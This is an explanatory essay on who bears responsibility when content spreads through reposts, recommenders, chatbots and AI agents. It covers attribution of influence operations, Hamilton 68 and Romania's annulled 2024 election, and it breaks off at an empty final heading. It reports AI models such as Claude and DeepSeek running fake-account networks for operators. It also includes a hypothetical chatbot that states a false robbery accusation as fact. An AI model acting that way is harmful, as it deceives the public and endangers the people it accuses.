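# Who is responsible when AI systems amplify harmful content they did not create

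## What does it mean to amplify harmful content rather than originate it?

Content on the internet usually reaches people through someone other than its author. A person writes a post, other users repost it, software on a platform such as Facebook or YouTube selects who sees it, and a chatbot may later repeat it in answer to a question. If the post then leads a crowd to attack an innocent person, several parties have contributed to the harm, though only one wrote the post. AI systems now do much of the work of spreading content, which makes it harder to say who should be held responsible for the result.

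The originator of a piece of content is the person or system that first made and published it. An amplifier is a person or system that didn't make the content but increases how many people see it or how much they trust it.

Writers on social media borrowed the word "amplifier" from electronics, where it means a device that increases a signal's amplitude, and never formally defined it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Algorithmic Displacement of Social Trust*. A definition that counts any reproduction of speech as amplification covers nearly everything that happens online, while one that counts only departures from some standard feed exempts that feed from scrutiny, even though somebody designed it too. The legal scholar Daphne Keller, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021), accepts that the concept has unclear boundaries and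 defines it roughly as platform features that increase people's exposure to content beyond what basic hosting and transmission would provide. Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court* describes other approaches, which stress an item's total reach, its reach compared with some counterfactual, or the user's lack of control over seeing it. The comparison with a counterfactual is the most useful of these for questions of responsibility because it isolates what a particular party changed, although nobody observes the counterfactual itself.

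### From making to repeating

In a report for the Council of Europe, Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan divided the life of a misleading message into creation, production (turning the message into a media product) and distribution. First Draft's *One year on, we’re still not recognizing the complexity of information disorder* introduces their work and notes that a different agent may act in each phase.

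Real cases tend to have more steps than that. *The Challenges of Countering Influence Operations* (Thomas, Thompson and Wanless, 2020) describes the spread of a video in which a man frightens a baby with gunshots. Someone made the video in Saudi Arabia, and someone, perhaps the same person, published it. An advocacy group in Australia then tweeted it with a caption that presented the scene as typical of Palestinian culture. The video was real but had nothing to do with Palestinians, so the caption changed what it conveyed. In September 2019, a website that relied on inflammatory stories built a short article around the tweet. The site was one of thirteen, probably run by a single operator, whose articles went out through at least nineteen social media pages that posted the same material within seconds of one another. The article drew more than 39,900 reactions, shares and comments on Facebook.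 Thomas and colleagues could not establish whether the false framing began with the advocacy group, or whether anyone in the chain meant to deceive.

Ranking is a further step, and unlike the others, it doesn't require a person to look at the item. Facebook's engineers wrote the rules in advance, and the software applied them to the article as it did to every other post. The last step, which was not yet common in 2019, involves a chatbot. A user who comes across the video now may ask a chatbot about it, and the chatbot may repeat the caption as an answer. At that point the company that offers the chatbot is acting, and the user who asked is too, in a small way.

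### Recommenders, chatbots and AI agents

A recommender, such as the one behind the Facebook feed or YouTube's suggested videos, selects and orders the content each user sees. It does not write the content, but it determines how prominently each item appears and who sees it. This can have a large effect on an item's reach. Keller reports that when Facebook demoted posts that fact-checkers had rated false, their viewership fell by 80 per cent on average.

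A chatbot is a language model (a program trained on text to produce more text) that answers questions in conversation. It may restate a claim from a web page or its training data. Each answer usually has only one reader, but it presents the claim in the even tone of a reference work, often without attribution to whoever first made it. The second half of the definition of an amplifier, the part about trust, matters here.

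An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and accounts that let it act, for example by posting or reposting. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than a hundred fake accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook for paying clients. The service used Anthropic's model Claude to write comments and to decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore individual posts by real users.

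Each of these systems has a developer, who built it, and an operator, who directs or deploys it for a purpose. In the case just described, Anthropic was the developer and the commercial service was the operator, acting for its clients. A platform that builds its own recommender is both developer and operator. When anyone can download a model, its developer and operator may never have had any contact. The Jerusalem Post (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that the Tel Aviv firm IntelEye had used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to run roughly 1,000 fake accounts, which among other things commented on posts to boost engagement. IntelEye denied running influence campaigns and described the work as defensive research.

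### What can be authentic

An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what an audience believes or does, often by deceptive means. The term is neutral, and Thomas and colleagues stress that it also covers campaigns that encourage people to vote. Some operations are objectionable, usually because they involve deception, but the deception is not necessarily in the content itself.

*Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) separates the people behind a campaign, the techniques they use and the material they spread. One of its examples was deceptive in all three. In September 2014, a set of Twitter accounts spread news of a chemical accident in Louisiana that had never happened. Officials soon recognised the story as a hoax. It emerged later that the accounts were working together to simulate a local panic, and it took some years more before the culprit was publicly identified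 as the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm". That campaign created its own content, whereas one that amplifies existing content can do so without a hoax, which was the first part of the 2014 campaign to be detected.

Content is authentic when a real person publishes it and speaks for themselves, whether or not it is true. A man who sincerely believes that the moon landings were a hoax publishes authentic content when he says so, but a paid writer who poses as a local mother does not, even if every sentence is accurate. An account is authentic when the person it appears to belong to runs it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) describes operations whose accounts were inauthentic because they invented the journalists and think tank behind them. Behaviour is authentic when the activity is what it looks like, which is not the case when a few people secretly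 coordinate many accounts. François describes the aim of such coordination as giving a small number of actors the apparent impact of a much larger number.

These properties often occur without one another. When Claude chose real users' posts for the fake accounts to share, the content was authentic but the accounts and the behaviour were not. In the network that Thomas and colleagues studied, the operators offered material to people who already ran Facebook pages and became administrators of those pages in return. The pages had largely genuine followers, but the coordination was hidden. Platforms have written rules for such cases. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines and said it had acted on "their behavior, not the content they posted". François notes that later analysis did find hate speech and doctored photographs in the material, but Facebook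 did not rely on them to justify the removals.

### Unlawful, false and harmful

Harmful content also spans several legal and factual categories. Some of it is unlawful, such as a defamatory post or a threat. Some of it is false, though much false speech is lawful, at least in the United States. Some lawful content does harm, whether it is false or true. Wardle and Derakhshan use the term "mal-information" for genuine information that someone shares to cause harm, often by making private matters public.

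Their other two terms depend on what the sharer knows and intends. Mis-information is false information that someone shares without meaning harm, and dis-information is false information that someone knowingly shares to cause harm. The same wording can therefore change category when someone else shares it. For example, a sincere mistake is mis-information when its author posts it, but it becomes dis-information if an operator who knows it is false spreads it to cause harm.

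Amplification matters more for some kinds of harmful content than for others. A threat is still a threat if only one person reads it, but a lawful falsehood about where to vote does more damage as it reaches more voters. Keller identifies this link between reach and harm as a major premise of proposals to regulate amplification.

### Three questions inside "attribution"

Investigators use "attribution" to mean an evidence-based judgement, stated with a degree of confidence, of who is behind an activity. *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) defines it as determining who is responsible for specific illicit actions or outcomes. The word "responsible" is ambiguous in that definition. It can mean that a party carried out the action, that the action caused the outcome, or that the party ought to answer for it through blame, a penalty or compensation. Evidence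 that settles one of these may not settle the others.

In the case of the service with the hundred accounts, Anthropic identified and banned the operator but did not confirm a link between the campaign and any state. The company reported that the campaign had contact with tens of thousands of real accounts and that nothing went viral, but neither fact shows whether anyone changed their mind. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, treats the influence of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question, even now that AI has made them larger and better. Knowing who ran a campaign may not help much in deciding who should answer for it, because distasteful operations do not always break a law or even a platform's rules, as Thomas and colleagues found.

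Analysts have partly separated these questions. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* proposes distribution as a fourth category alongside François's three, and Pamment's *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* adds degree and effect. According to the guide *ABCDE Framework*, degree covers how the content spread and which audiences it reached, and effect covers its overall impact. None of these categories covers blame. Pamment and Smith do call for a legal and ethical assessment of whether assigning blame would be proportionate and what might follow from it, but that is a separate problem from how to divide blame between an originator and several amplifiers.

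### Where amplifying shades into originating

To amplify content is to spread it further, but people and language models seldom pass it on unchanged. Pamment and Smith observe that influence operations play out in public debate, where it is hard to separate the originator of a narrative from those who "amplify and add to" it. These additions blur the line between amplifying and originating. A workable test is to identify the harmful claim and find who first circulated it. By this test, one party can amplify a video and originate a claim about it.

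By that test, a faithful translation amplifies. It carries the same claim to people who could not read it before, which may be the most consequential step in spreading a harmful claim. A mistranslation that turns "questioned by police" into "charged by police" originates the claim that the person was charged. Polishing the language is a milder case. Anthropic found fraudsters who gave Claude text in clumsy English and asked it to rewrite the text as a native speaker would. Such a rewrite can leave every claim unchanged and still make readers more willing to believe the text.

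Summaries are riskier than they look because they have to leave something out, and qualifications are the easiest thing to drop. If a post reads "I think it was him, but it was dark" and the summary reads "a witness identified him", the summariser has originated the certainty, though the accusation came from the witness.

When someone adds a new caption, it is usually clear what they originated. Whoever wrote that the Saudi video showed Palestinian culture originated that claim, but not the video. Wardle's list of seven types of misleading material, which the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe reproduces, includes "false connection", where a headline or caption does not fit the content, and "false context", where genuine material appears in a misleading setting.

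A real clip stripped of its context is harder to classify, because the person who cuts it adds no words and every remaining frame is real. Suppose a video shows a man being struck and then striking back, and someone publishes only the second half. Viewers will conclude that he started the fight. Nobody had made that claim before the cut, which is a good reason to treat the editor as its originator. But in such cases the test depends on what a reasonable viewer would infer, and people will disagree about that, especially when the cut was only meant to save time.

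A chatbot that repeats a false claim and cites its source is amplifying the claim rather than originating it. The citation lets a careful reader check the claim, but it may also give the claim authority it never had. If the source is a resident's post accusing a man of something, the chatbot can truthfully say "one resident has accused him", but saying "he did it" with a link to the post asserts the falsehood, which is a worse kind of amplification. Calling a party an amplifier means that the claim came from someone else, but it doesn't determine how much responsibility that party should bear.

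### The shopkeeper

Suppose a resident of a small town sees a man rob an elderly neighbour at dusk. She sincerely believes he is the keeper of a nearby shop, but she is mistaken. That evening she writes on a social network, under her own name, that the shopkeeper is the robber, and she names him. Some friends read the post.

An operator who wants to stir up anger in the town comes across the post. He has AI agents running 300 fake accounts with local-looking profiles, and he instructs them to repost the accusation word for word. The platform's recommender promotes posts that attract a burst of activity, so it begins showing this one to people who follow neither the resident nor any of the 300 accounts. Many of them repost it in good faith. The next day, a man who has heard a rumour asks a chatbot what the shopkeeper did. The chatbot finds the post and replies that the shopkeeper robbed an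 elderly neighbour, linking to the post as its source. That night, a group of people smash the shop's windows and set fire to the stock.

The resident is the originator, and her post is authentic content, even though it is false. The agents, the recommender, the chatbot and the users who reposted in good faith are all amplifiers, but only the operator disguised what his accounts were. He wrote no part of the accusation. The platform built and operates its recommender, a separate company offers the chatbot, and the operator's agents run on a model he downloaded from a developer who does not know of him.

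## How do investigators work out who is behind an influence operation?

An investigator looking into the attack on the shop would find the resident at once, because she posted under her own name. The operator would be much harder to find, because his 300 accounts only reposted her words, and the content and style of those posts point to her. The way he set up and ran the accounts is the only evidence that might identify him.

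Pamment and Smith sort such clues into technical, behavioural and contextual evidence, and add a legal and ethical assessment of whether to name anyone. They devised this framework in 2022 for two centres that advise governments, NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence and Hybrid COE, a European centre that works on covert threats such as disinformation. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) tests the framework on Russian campaigns, mostly with data from Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications.

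### Traces, behaviour and context

Technical evidence consists of the traces that people leave in computer systems. After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, looked for websites that continued the outlets' work under other names. They compared when each site first appeared, which servers it used, and which Google Analytics account received its visitor statistics. Two sites that share an account are very probably run by the same people. To avoid false matches, the analysts required at least two technical indicators before counting a site as part of RT's network.

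The technical evidence was much weaker for fondfbr.ru, the website of a foundation established by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the founder of the Internet Research Agency. Smith and colleagues note that the site had a private registrant, a Russian registrar, a free security certificate and an internet address shared with about 1,700 other sites. They concede that harmless websites can have each of these features, but argue that the combination is stronger evidence. That argument is limited, because cheap hosting often comes with both a free certificate and a shared address. The attribution rests mainly on the foundation's publicly known connection to Prigozhin.

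Behavioural evidence concerns how accounts act. In a campaign about corruption in Ukraine, several channels on the messaging service Telegram posted the same material within one to three minutes of one another. In one incident, eleven accounts left nineteen nearly identical comments under posts by Ukrainian media, and the wording matched templates that a Telegram channel named Digital Army of Russia had handed out. The templates are stronger evidence than the timing, because ordinary companies also schedule posts to appear in several places at once, while a template points to someone who gave instructions. Analysts can record such behaviour using DISARM, a catalogue of about 391 techniques, to help them recognise it in other campaigns.

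Contextual evidence covers a campaign's content, its timing and who stands to gain from it. Messages about Ukrainian corruption multiplied after President Zelenskyy visited the United States in December 2023, reviving an old accusation that Ukrainian elites misuse Western aid. These messages suit Russia, but asking who benefits can mislead because, as Pamment and Smith point out, an operator can design a campaign to look like someone else's work. In the shopkeeper's town, the simultaneous reposts would show that somebody had coordinated the accounts, and a quarrel over the shop's lease might suggest who, but neither would prove that person's involvement.

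The legal and ethical assessment covers whether investigators may collect a piece of evidence and whether they should publish a name; it does not help to identify anyone. Smith and colleagues suggest that an analyst might decline to name an EU resident who spreads pro-Kremlin messages, since that person has a right to free expression, but might name them after finding a direct link to a Russian company. *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (Smith, Bateman and Jackson, 2022) warns that real people may face censorship if investigators wrongly assign their posts to an operation, and that governments may impose sanctions on the wrong state.

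### Who holds the evidence

Different people can see different parts of this evidence. Anyone can use open sources, such as the public records of who owns a web domain. Proprietary sources belong to companies, such as a platform that can see that one user created dozens of accounts. Classified sources belong mainly to governments and include intercepted communications. Pamment and Smith combine these three types of source with their four categories in a grid of twelve boxes, and observe that few investigators, if any, have access to all the evidence.

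A journalist in the shopkeeper's town could see that 300 accounts had posted the same words, but only the platform could check whether they had all signed up from one internet address. An intelligence agency might be able to read the operator's messages, but it would need a legal reason and would probably have more urgent cases than the shop fire.

Even platforms, which have privileged access to information about their own accounts, seldom know who paid for them. Pamment and Smith examined a database of takedowns, in which platforms announce that they have removed a network of accounts. Public relations and marketing firms made up about 21 per cent of the attributions, and governments made up 7 per cent. Many of the firms probably had clients whom the platforms could not identify.

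Governments may know more, but they publish little. When the United States released the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, officials blacked out 46 per cent of the section on influence operations, more than in any other section.

### Inherited attributions

Pamment and Smith also reviewed 59 reports on influence operations that 24 organisations published between 2017 and 2020. Nineteen reports made their own attribution, 26 cited someone else's, ten added evidence to someone else's, and four named nobody. More than half (36 of 59) therefore relied on an attribution that someone else had made, often a platform.

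An attribution inherited from a platform is hard to check because the platform usually doesn't share the technical data behind it. Before removing a network, the platform usually tells a few trusted research teams and may point them to public examples. The teams write up what they can see. After the platform deletes the accounts, other researchers can study only what they happened to save. The teams' report may show convincingly that the accounts worked together, but it can rarely show who ran them. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, acknowledged in a 2020 report that it could not verify a platform's attribution of a network to Russian military intelligence.

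Only ten of the 59 reports gave a level of confidence, which was high in eight and medium in two. The others that named a culprit presented the attribution as fact, though some acknowledged that they could not verify it. When a platform, a research institute and a newspaper all name the same culprit, they may therefore be relying on a single judgement.

The trusted teams also have little incentive to contradict a platform because they depend on it for access. The review is several years old, but outsiders now have less data because platforms imposed further restrictions in 2024 and 2025, as Smith and colleagues note.

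### Why originators are hard to isolate

Investigators took much of their thinking about attribution from cybersecurity, where the task is often easier. Forensic evidence can usually show whether someone broke into a network, and the main hacking groups have recognisable methods. An influence operation takes place in public debate, which anyone may lawfully join, so real people soon mix with the operator's accounts. In 2018, Facebook removed a group that an adversary had created to promote a demonstration, after hundreds of real people had signed up to take part. Pamment and Smith argue that the adversary had hardly caused the issue that drew those people.

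Operators make attribution harder by laundering content, which means passing it through intermediaries to hide its source or make the source look independent. Smith and colleagues divide the process into placement, layering and integration, and illustrate it with a false story about Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady. In September 2023, someone placed a video on a private Instagram account. A woman in the video claimed to be a former intern at the jeweller Cartier, said Zelenska had spent $1.1 million there, and showed a receipt. In the layering stage, a YouTube account with no earlier activity reposted the video, and websites and Telegram channels that imitated Russian and Ukrainian sources spread it further. Russian-aligned media then integrated the story into wider debate by citing it as proof of corruption. The Italian news site Open later disproved the story by finding that the woman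 was a student from St Petersburg with no ties to Cartier, but this did not identify whoever had commissioned the video.

A simpler method is to replace a weak source with a more respectable one. At least seventeen Kremlin-linked outlets ran a false report that Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers had attacked each other. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti credited the Telegram channel of Andrey Marochko, a known propagandist. Other outlets credited RIA Novosti or another state agency, TASS. But TASS had published the story before Marochko did, so his post cannot have been its source, and anyone who traced the citations back to him would have identified the wrong origin.

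Generative AI makes it easier to disguise where an article came from. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, monitors what it calls foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). EEAS (2026) describes about twelve websites whose operators used AI to paraphrase and translate articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN and published the results as original work. Paraphrasing defeats a search for identical text, but the operators left error messages on the pages and AI prompts in the file names of some site icons. The main domain's registration also led to a state-owned company.

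### How closely a state is involved

Investigators who identify the people behind a campaign may still not know what part a government played. Labels such as "Kremlin-backed" help little because they can mean anything from approval to direct orders. In 2012 Jason Healey proposed a more exact scale for cyberattacks, the spectrum of state responsibility. He argued that knowing which state to blame matters more to policymakers than knowing who carried out a particular attack.

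Smith and colleagues adapt Healey's ten steps to influence operations. The first two describe governments that forbid attacks from their territory and either help to stop them or lack the means to. These two are hard to adapt because a liberal democracy cannot forbid most political persuasion without restricting free speech. The table gives the other eight.

| Step | What the state does | Evidence needed |
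|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Knows of the operation but takes no official action | Signs that officials knew and let it continue |
| Encouraged | Encourages third parties, who control the operation | Officials endorse or repeat its claims, which fit the state's political aims |
| Shaped | Gives third parties some support | Informal contact with officials, shared board memberships, or claims that change when official ones do |
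| Coordinated | Coordinates third parties and helps them, often covertly | Shared information, contracts or technical support |
| Ordered | Has proxies run the operation on its behalf | Direct command and control |
| Rogue-conducted | Does not know or approve of what its own officials are doing | Officials' involvement, and proof that the government had not sanctioned it |
| Executed and integrated | Controls the operation directly | Use of government staff and resources |

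Evidence for the lower steps is easy to find but often has an innocent explanation. A government may ignore an operation because it breaks no law or because hardly anyone has noticed it, and an official may repeat a claim because he believes it. Evidence for the higher steps would be more conclusive, but contracts and orders are usually secret, so an investigator with only open sources can seldom establish anything above the middle of the scale.

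The step investigators choose on Healey's scale can affect the response. Smith and colleagues suggest that a state-shaped operation may merit a diplomatic protest, while a state-integrated one could justify sanctions or legal action. Healey designed the scale for states, but similar steps could describe how responsible an operator is for an AI agent's actions.

### Why confidence comes as a range

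Smith and colleagues placed the campaign about Ukrainian corruption between "shaped" and "coordinated" with high confidence. They had no payment records or contracts, and based their case for coordination on other signs, such as amplification by state-aligned media and claims that shifted with official rhetoric.

The analysts justified their confidence by arguing that several independent kinds of evidence agreed. The contextual evidence is less independent than it looks. The analysts had drawn 86 incidents from more than 130,000 messages about corruption, and had classed incidents as pro-Kremlin according to their claims and the channels that spread them. Because they chose the material partly for its resemblance to Kremlin propaganda, they could not treat that resemblance as separate evidence of Russian involvement. The comment templates from the Digital Army of Russia are better evidence,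 although they show only who supplied the wording, not whether a government had asked for it.

A single level of confidence can also hide differences within a network. An official government account has a declared owner, so investigators can attribute it with high confidence. An anonymous account that amplifies the same posts might belong to a government employee, a paid contractor or a sincere supporter, so investigators may attribute it with only medium or low confidence. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a range. An investigator in the shopkeeper's town might be almost certain that most of the 300 accounts worked together, but unsure about a few that joined late and could belong to angry locals.

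Investigators also need to define the words they use for confidence. Among the scales that Smith and colleagues compare, a probability of 70 per cent is "medium" on one and "high" on another. They used "high" for the corruption campaign to mean at least 80 per cent, which is "very high" on the second scale.

### Channels that nobody can attribute

The EEAS's FIMI Exposure Matrix sorts the channels that take part in foreign campaigns into four categories. Official state channels include the accounts of a foreign ministry. State-controlled outlets, such as RT, are media that a government openly or demonstrably runs. State-linked channels hide their connection to a government, but investigators have found enough evidence to establish it. State-aligned channels behave similarly and consistently spread similar material, but investigators lack the evidence to attribute them to a state. EUvsDisinfo,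 the EEAS's website on Russian disinformation, lists the indicators that analysts use to place a channel, including financial records, shared computer infrastructure, and habits such as republishing or automatically translating another outlet's articles.

In 2025, EEAS recorded 540 incidents involving about 10,500 channels. It attributed 29 per cent to Russia and 6 per cent to China. It did not attribute the remaining 65 per cent, although it saw signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. Among the roughly 3,000 most active channels, 86 per cent were merely state-aligned by one EEAS count and 91 per cent by another.

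EEAS treats these aligned channels as mostly covert parts of the same apparatus. Many probably are, but alignment only shows resemblance, and a blogger who admires Russia and often shares RT's articles may closely resemble a hidden asset. People have raised similar doubts about Hamilton 68, a dashboard that tracked Twitter accounts linked to Russian messaging, and about the online campaigning before Romania's annulled 2024 presidential election.

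EEAS also warns that its data are a selective sample and do not represent all such activity. Its analysts do not cover every region or language, and 88 per cent of the recorded instances were on X, partly because data from X are easier to obtain. The figures for successive years are also hard to compare. EUvsDisinfo reported 505 incidents and some 38,000 channels for 2024. The number of channels fell by almost three quarters the following year, although attacks became more frequent according to EEAS, so the fall is probably due more to the sampling than to any change in what the operators did. The 29 per cent figure also does not mean that Russia runs 29 per cent of the world's influence operations. Pamment and Smith similarly suspected that Russia was the most common culprit in the reports they reviewed partly because investigators knew its methods well.

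Some networks amplify more than one influence operation. EEAS found a network of automated accounts on X that boosted posts from both Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned campaign built on fake videos, and Spamouflage, a China-aligned campaign. The accounts seemed to work from a list of posts to promote, which suggests that the network's owner sells amplification to whoever pays. An investigator who traced that owner would still need payment records or private messages to identify the customers.

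## What happens to attribution when the amplified content is authentic?

An account that spreads a government's messages may belong to that government or to a sincere supporter, and authentic content does little to show which. Investigators and their readers have mistaken supporters for government accounts and government accounts for supporters. The best-documented examples are an American project that tracked Twitter accounts and the dispute over Romania's 2024 presidential election.

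### Hamilton 68

In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund in Washington, launched Hamilton 68, a public dashboard that showed, almost in real time, what roughly 600 Twitter accounts were posting about. Schafer (2018) explains in *A View from the Digital Trenches* that its makers meant it as an early warning system for Russian influence operations. Visitors could see the accounts' most common hashtags, topics and links, but not their names.

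The makers looked for networks of accounts that engaged with content from openly Russian media and known influence operations. An algorithm based on the work of J.M. Berger, one of four outside researchers on the project, then picked the most influential accounts in those networks. Nobody checked every account individually. The Alliance for Securing Democracy later said this was because the team wanted to study networks as a whole.

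This procedure doesn't test who runs an account. An American who often shared RT articles and was followed by others who did the same could easily qualify. The makers knew this. The German Marshall Fund's *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, which appeared about six months after the launch, lists three kinds of account: those the Russian government probably controlled, those of "patriotic" pro-Russian users with loose ties to it or none, and those of people whom the first two groups had influenced and who eagerly amplified Russian themes, perhaps without realising it. The guide says that as many as 2 per cent of the accounts, or about twelve, might be irrelevant to influence operations. But it counted sincere Americans who amplified Russian themes as relevant, so this figure doesn't measure how many of the accounts were Russian.

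Shared amplification is weak evidence of origin because sincere users can greatly outnumber covert ones. Suppose 100 covert Russian accounts are active in a debate and 90 of them push a certain hashtag. Suppose also that 100,000 Americans follow the debate and 5 per cent of them push the same hashtag because they agree with it. Then 5,090 accounts are pushing it, and fewer than 2 per cent of them are Russian. These numbers are invented. An investigator needs the real ones, which the dashboard could not provide because it followed only the accounts on its own list.

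Journalists began using the dashboard immediately. Two days after its launch, the New York Times cited it in an article about Russian efforts to amplify #FireMcMaster, a campaign against President Trump's national security adviser, H.R. McMaster. Schafer notes that at least eleven accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency did call for McMaster's dismissal on the day the dashboard opened. But their involvement does not show where the campaign began, or that it would have failed without them.

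The argument over #ReleaseTheMemo was more heated. People used the hashtag in early 2018 to demand that Congress publish a Republican memo about the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump adviser. Critics say the dashboard wrongly suggested a foreign link. The Alliance for Securing Democracy answers that Twitter's data later showed more than 5,000 mentions of the hashtag by accounts that Twitter tied to foreign operations. It adds that its analysts said at the time that Russian-linked accounts probably made up "a very, very small percentage" of the activity. Both sides can be right, since Russian accounts may join a campaign that Americans started and would have carried on without them. The German Marshall Fund guide had already made the same point about hashtags in general.

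In January 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal Twitter correspondence about the dashboard in a series called the Twitter Files. By his account, Twitter's trust and safety staff had called the network a "scam", and the list included ordinary Americans, Canadians and Britons. The dashboard's makers dispute that description of their work, but say they had frank and useful debates with the Twitter team and shared its frustration at how people misread the data. They also say that some of the people Taibbi named had contributed to RT or worked for outlets that Russian state media often retweeted. This explains why the algorithm chose these people but, as the makers accept, doesn't make them agents of Russia.

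The dashboard's makers mostly blame journalists, pundits and politicians for leaving out the caveats. Taibbi's reply, Racket News' *Hamilton 68*, quotes the original site, which labelled the relevant part of the dashboard "Content Tweeted by Bots and Trolls" and offered journalists a way to "appropriately identify Russian-sponsored information campaigns". His criticism is fair, because far more people read a label than a methodology paper, and this label didn't mention the real users whom the method was bound to pick up.

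The mistake was harder to correct because the dashboard's makers kept the account names secret. They had good reasons, as they wanted to protect real users from harassment and avoid alerting covert operators. But outsiders could not count the Russian accounts, and people on the list could not object because they didn't know they were on it. The makers closed the dashboard in December 2018. Its successor, Hamilton 2.0, follows only accounts openly linked to a state, which prevents it from mistaking private citizens for covert agents in the same way but also leaves it unable to detect covert agents.

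The data could support a statement such as "accounts that often share Russian messages are promoting this hashtag". Many readers went further and concluded that the accounts were Russian, or that the hashtag was.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent with little support in early November polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with nearly 23 per cent of the vote. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. President Klaus Iohannis then released intelligence documents about the online campaign for Georgescu, and on 6 December the court annulled the election. Many of the people who promoted him were real influencers and volunteers, so the dispute has largely been about who organised and paid for the promotion.

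Šlerka and Stănoiu (2024) summarise the intelligence documents in *How TikTok Almost Won the Presidency for Romania’s Far-Right Candidate*. TikTok's answers to the European Commission appear in the US House Judiciary Committee's staff report *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026). Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) describes a larger network that TikTok disclosed in 2025. Pușcaș (2026), in *Bogdan Peschir, financier of Calin Georgescu's TikTok campaign, indicted for bribing voters*, sets out the case against Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian programmer who sent money to other TikTok users under the name "bogpr".

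| Source of the claim | What it says about the boosting | What it says about the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian intelligence, documents released in December 2024 | About 25,000 TikTok accounts became more active two weeks before the vote, and 797 accounts created in 2016 had been largely inactive until 11 November | The methods resembled those of Russian campaigns |
| TikTok, 7 and 13 December 2024 | No evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts; three covert networks, of which one promoted Georgescu and had fewer than 2,000 followers | The pro-Georgescu network operated from Romania, and none of the three from Russia |
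| TikTok, 2025 | A network of 27,217 accounts tried to promote Georgescu and the far-right party AUR with mass comments | The accounts worked through a seller of fake engagement |
| House Judiciary Committee, February 2026 | Relies on TikTok's statements of December 2024 | Another Romanian party paid, and the Russian role is unproven |
| Romanian prosecutors, October 2026 | Gifts and cryptocurrency worth $290,225 went to influencers and other TikTok users | Peșchir paid |

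The figures of 25,000 and 27,217 may not describe the same accounts. The intelligence services described activity before the first round, while TikTok dated the network it found to December and said that the network posted comments for a party as well as for Georgescu. The similar totals therefore do not confirm each other. The later finding also does not prove that TikTok misled anyone on 7 December, because it may not yet have found the network.

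Some of the evidence for a botnet also fits a crowd of supporters. The documents describe the accounts' use of separate internet addresses as a way to avoid detection, but real volunteers would normally have separate addresses too. Albert (2024), in *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, cites an investigation by the research group DFRLab, which found that organisers on Telegram sent material to thousands of "volunteers" and told them to personalise it before posting, which kept TikTok's filters from treating the posts as spam. Albert notes that such coordination is not necessarily illegal. The 797 old accounts are harder to explain innocently, because hundreds of unconnected people would be very unlikely to leave their accounts idle for eight years and then return at the same moment.

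The evidence of hidden payment is stronger because it comes from several sources. According to the intelligence documents, a South African firm offered creators up to $1,000 per video, and influencers followed scripts written for them. Four days after the vote, TikTok told Romania's media regulator that it had seen suspicious activity around videos that might be undisclosed paid promotion. Journalists at the Romanian outlet Context.ro found that websites linked to AUR had spent €46,000 promoting Georgescu between 26 November and 2 December. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. It is therefore well established that some of the promotion was paid and undisclosed, and that organisers coordinated part of it.

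TikTok's recommender also gave Georgescu much more prominence than his rival Elena Lasconi in a test of the app's "For You" feed by the campaign group Global Witness. Albert leaves open how much of this was due to manipulation and how much to ordinary users' interest in him.

### Who paid, and for what

As Šlerka and Stănoiu summarise it, the documents' case against Russia rests largely on the intelligence services' comparison of the campaign with "Brother by Brother", a Russian operation in Ukraine that also used influencers with small followings. But advertisers routinely use such influencers, and a Romanian operator could have copied the method from them or from the Russians. The resemblance is a reason to investigate Russia, but it is not enough on its own to attribute the campaign to Russia. Any secret evidence may be stronger, but outsiders cannot assess it.

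TikTok's statements have the opposite weakness. They place the pro-Georgescu network in Romania, but its client could have been anywhere. TikTok also had an interest in the answer, since the European Commission was examining how it had handled the election. President Nicușor Dan, who won the repeat election in May 2025, said that the American report only partly reflected the response of a single private company (Năstase, 2026, *Nicusor Dan*). According to Veridica's *FAKE NEWS*, TikTok's public reports also described covert networks and the removal of tens of thousands of fake accounts and interactions.

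The House Judiciary Committee report is a partisan document, written by Republicans to accuse the European Commission of censorship. The Commission called the allegations "pure nonsense", according to *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference* (Nuttall, 2026). The TikTok documents quoted in the report are still useful evidence that the company repeatedly told European officials it had not found a Russian operation, though this does not show that there was none. The report also relies on TikTok's statements from December 2024, although the company had since disclosed the much larger network.

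The committee also cites media reports, based on evidence from Romania's tax authority, that the centre-right National Liberal Party had paid for the supposedly Russian campaign. But the party had its own candidate, Nicolae Ciucă, and Buciu (2026), in *Stenograme*, reports that someone diverted a campaign for him and adapted it to support Georgescu. If that is right, the party unintentionally funded a rival, and the payment records show who paid for the campaign but not who planned to use it for Georgescu.

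Georgescu may also have had more than one sponsor. A wealthy supporter, websites close to a party, a diverted influencer campaign and volunteers could all have boosted him at once, and Russia could have too. Evidence of a domestic payer doesn't rule out a foreign one, so the committee's argument is weaker than it looks.

### The Romanian cases in late 2026

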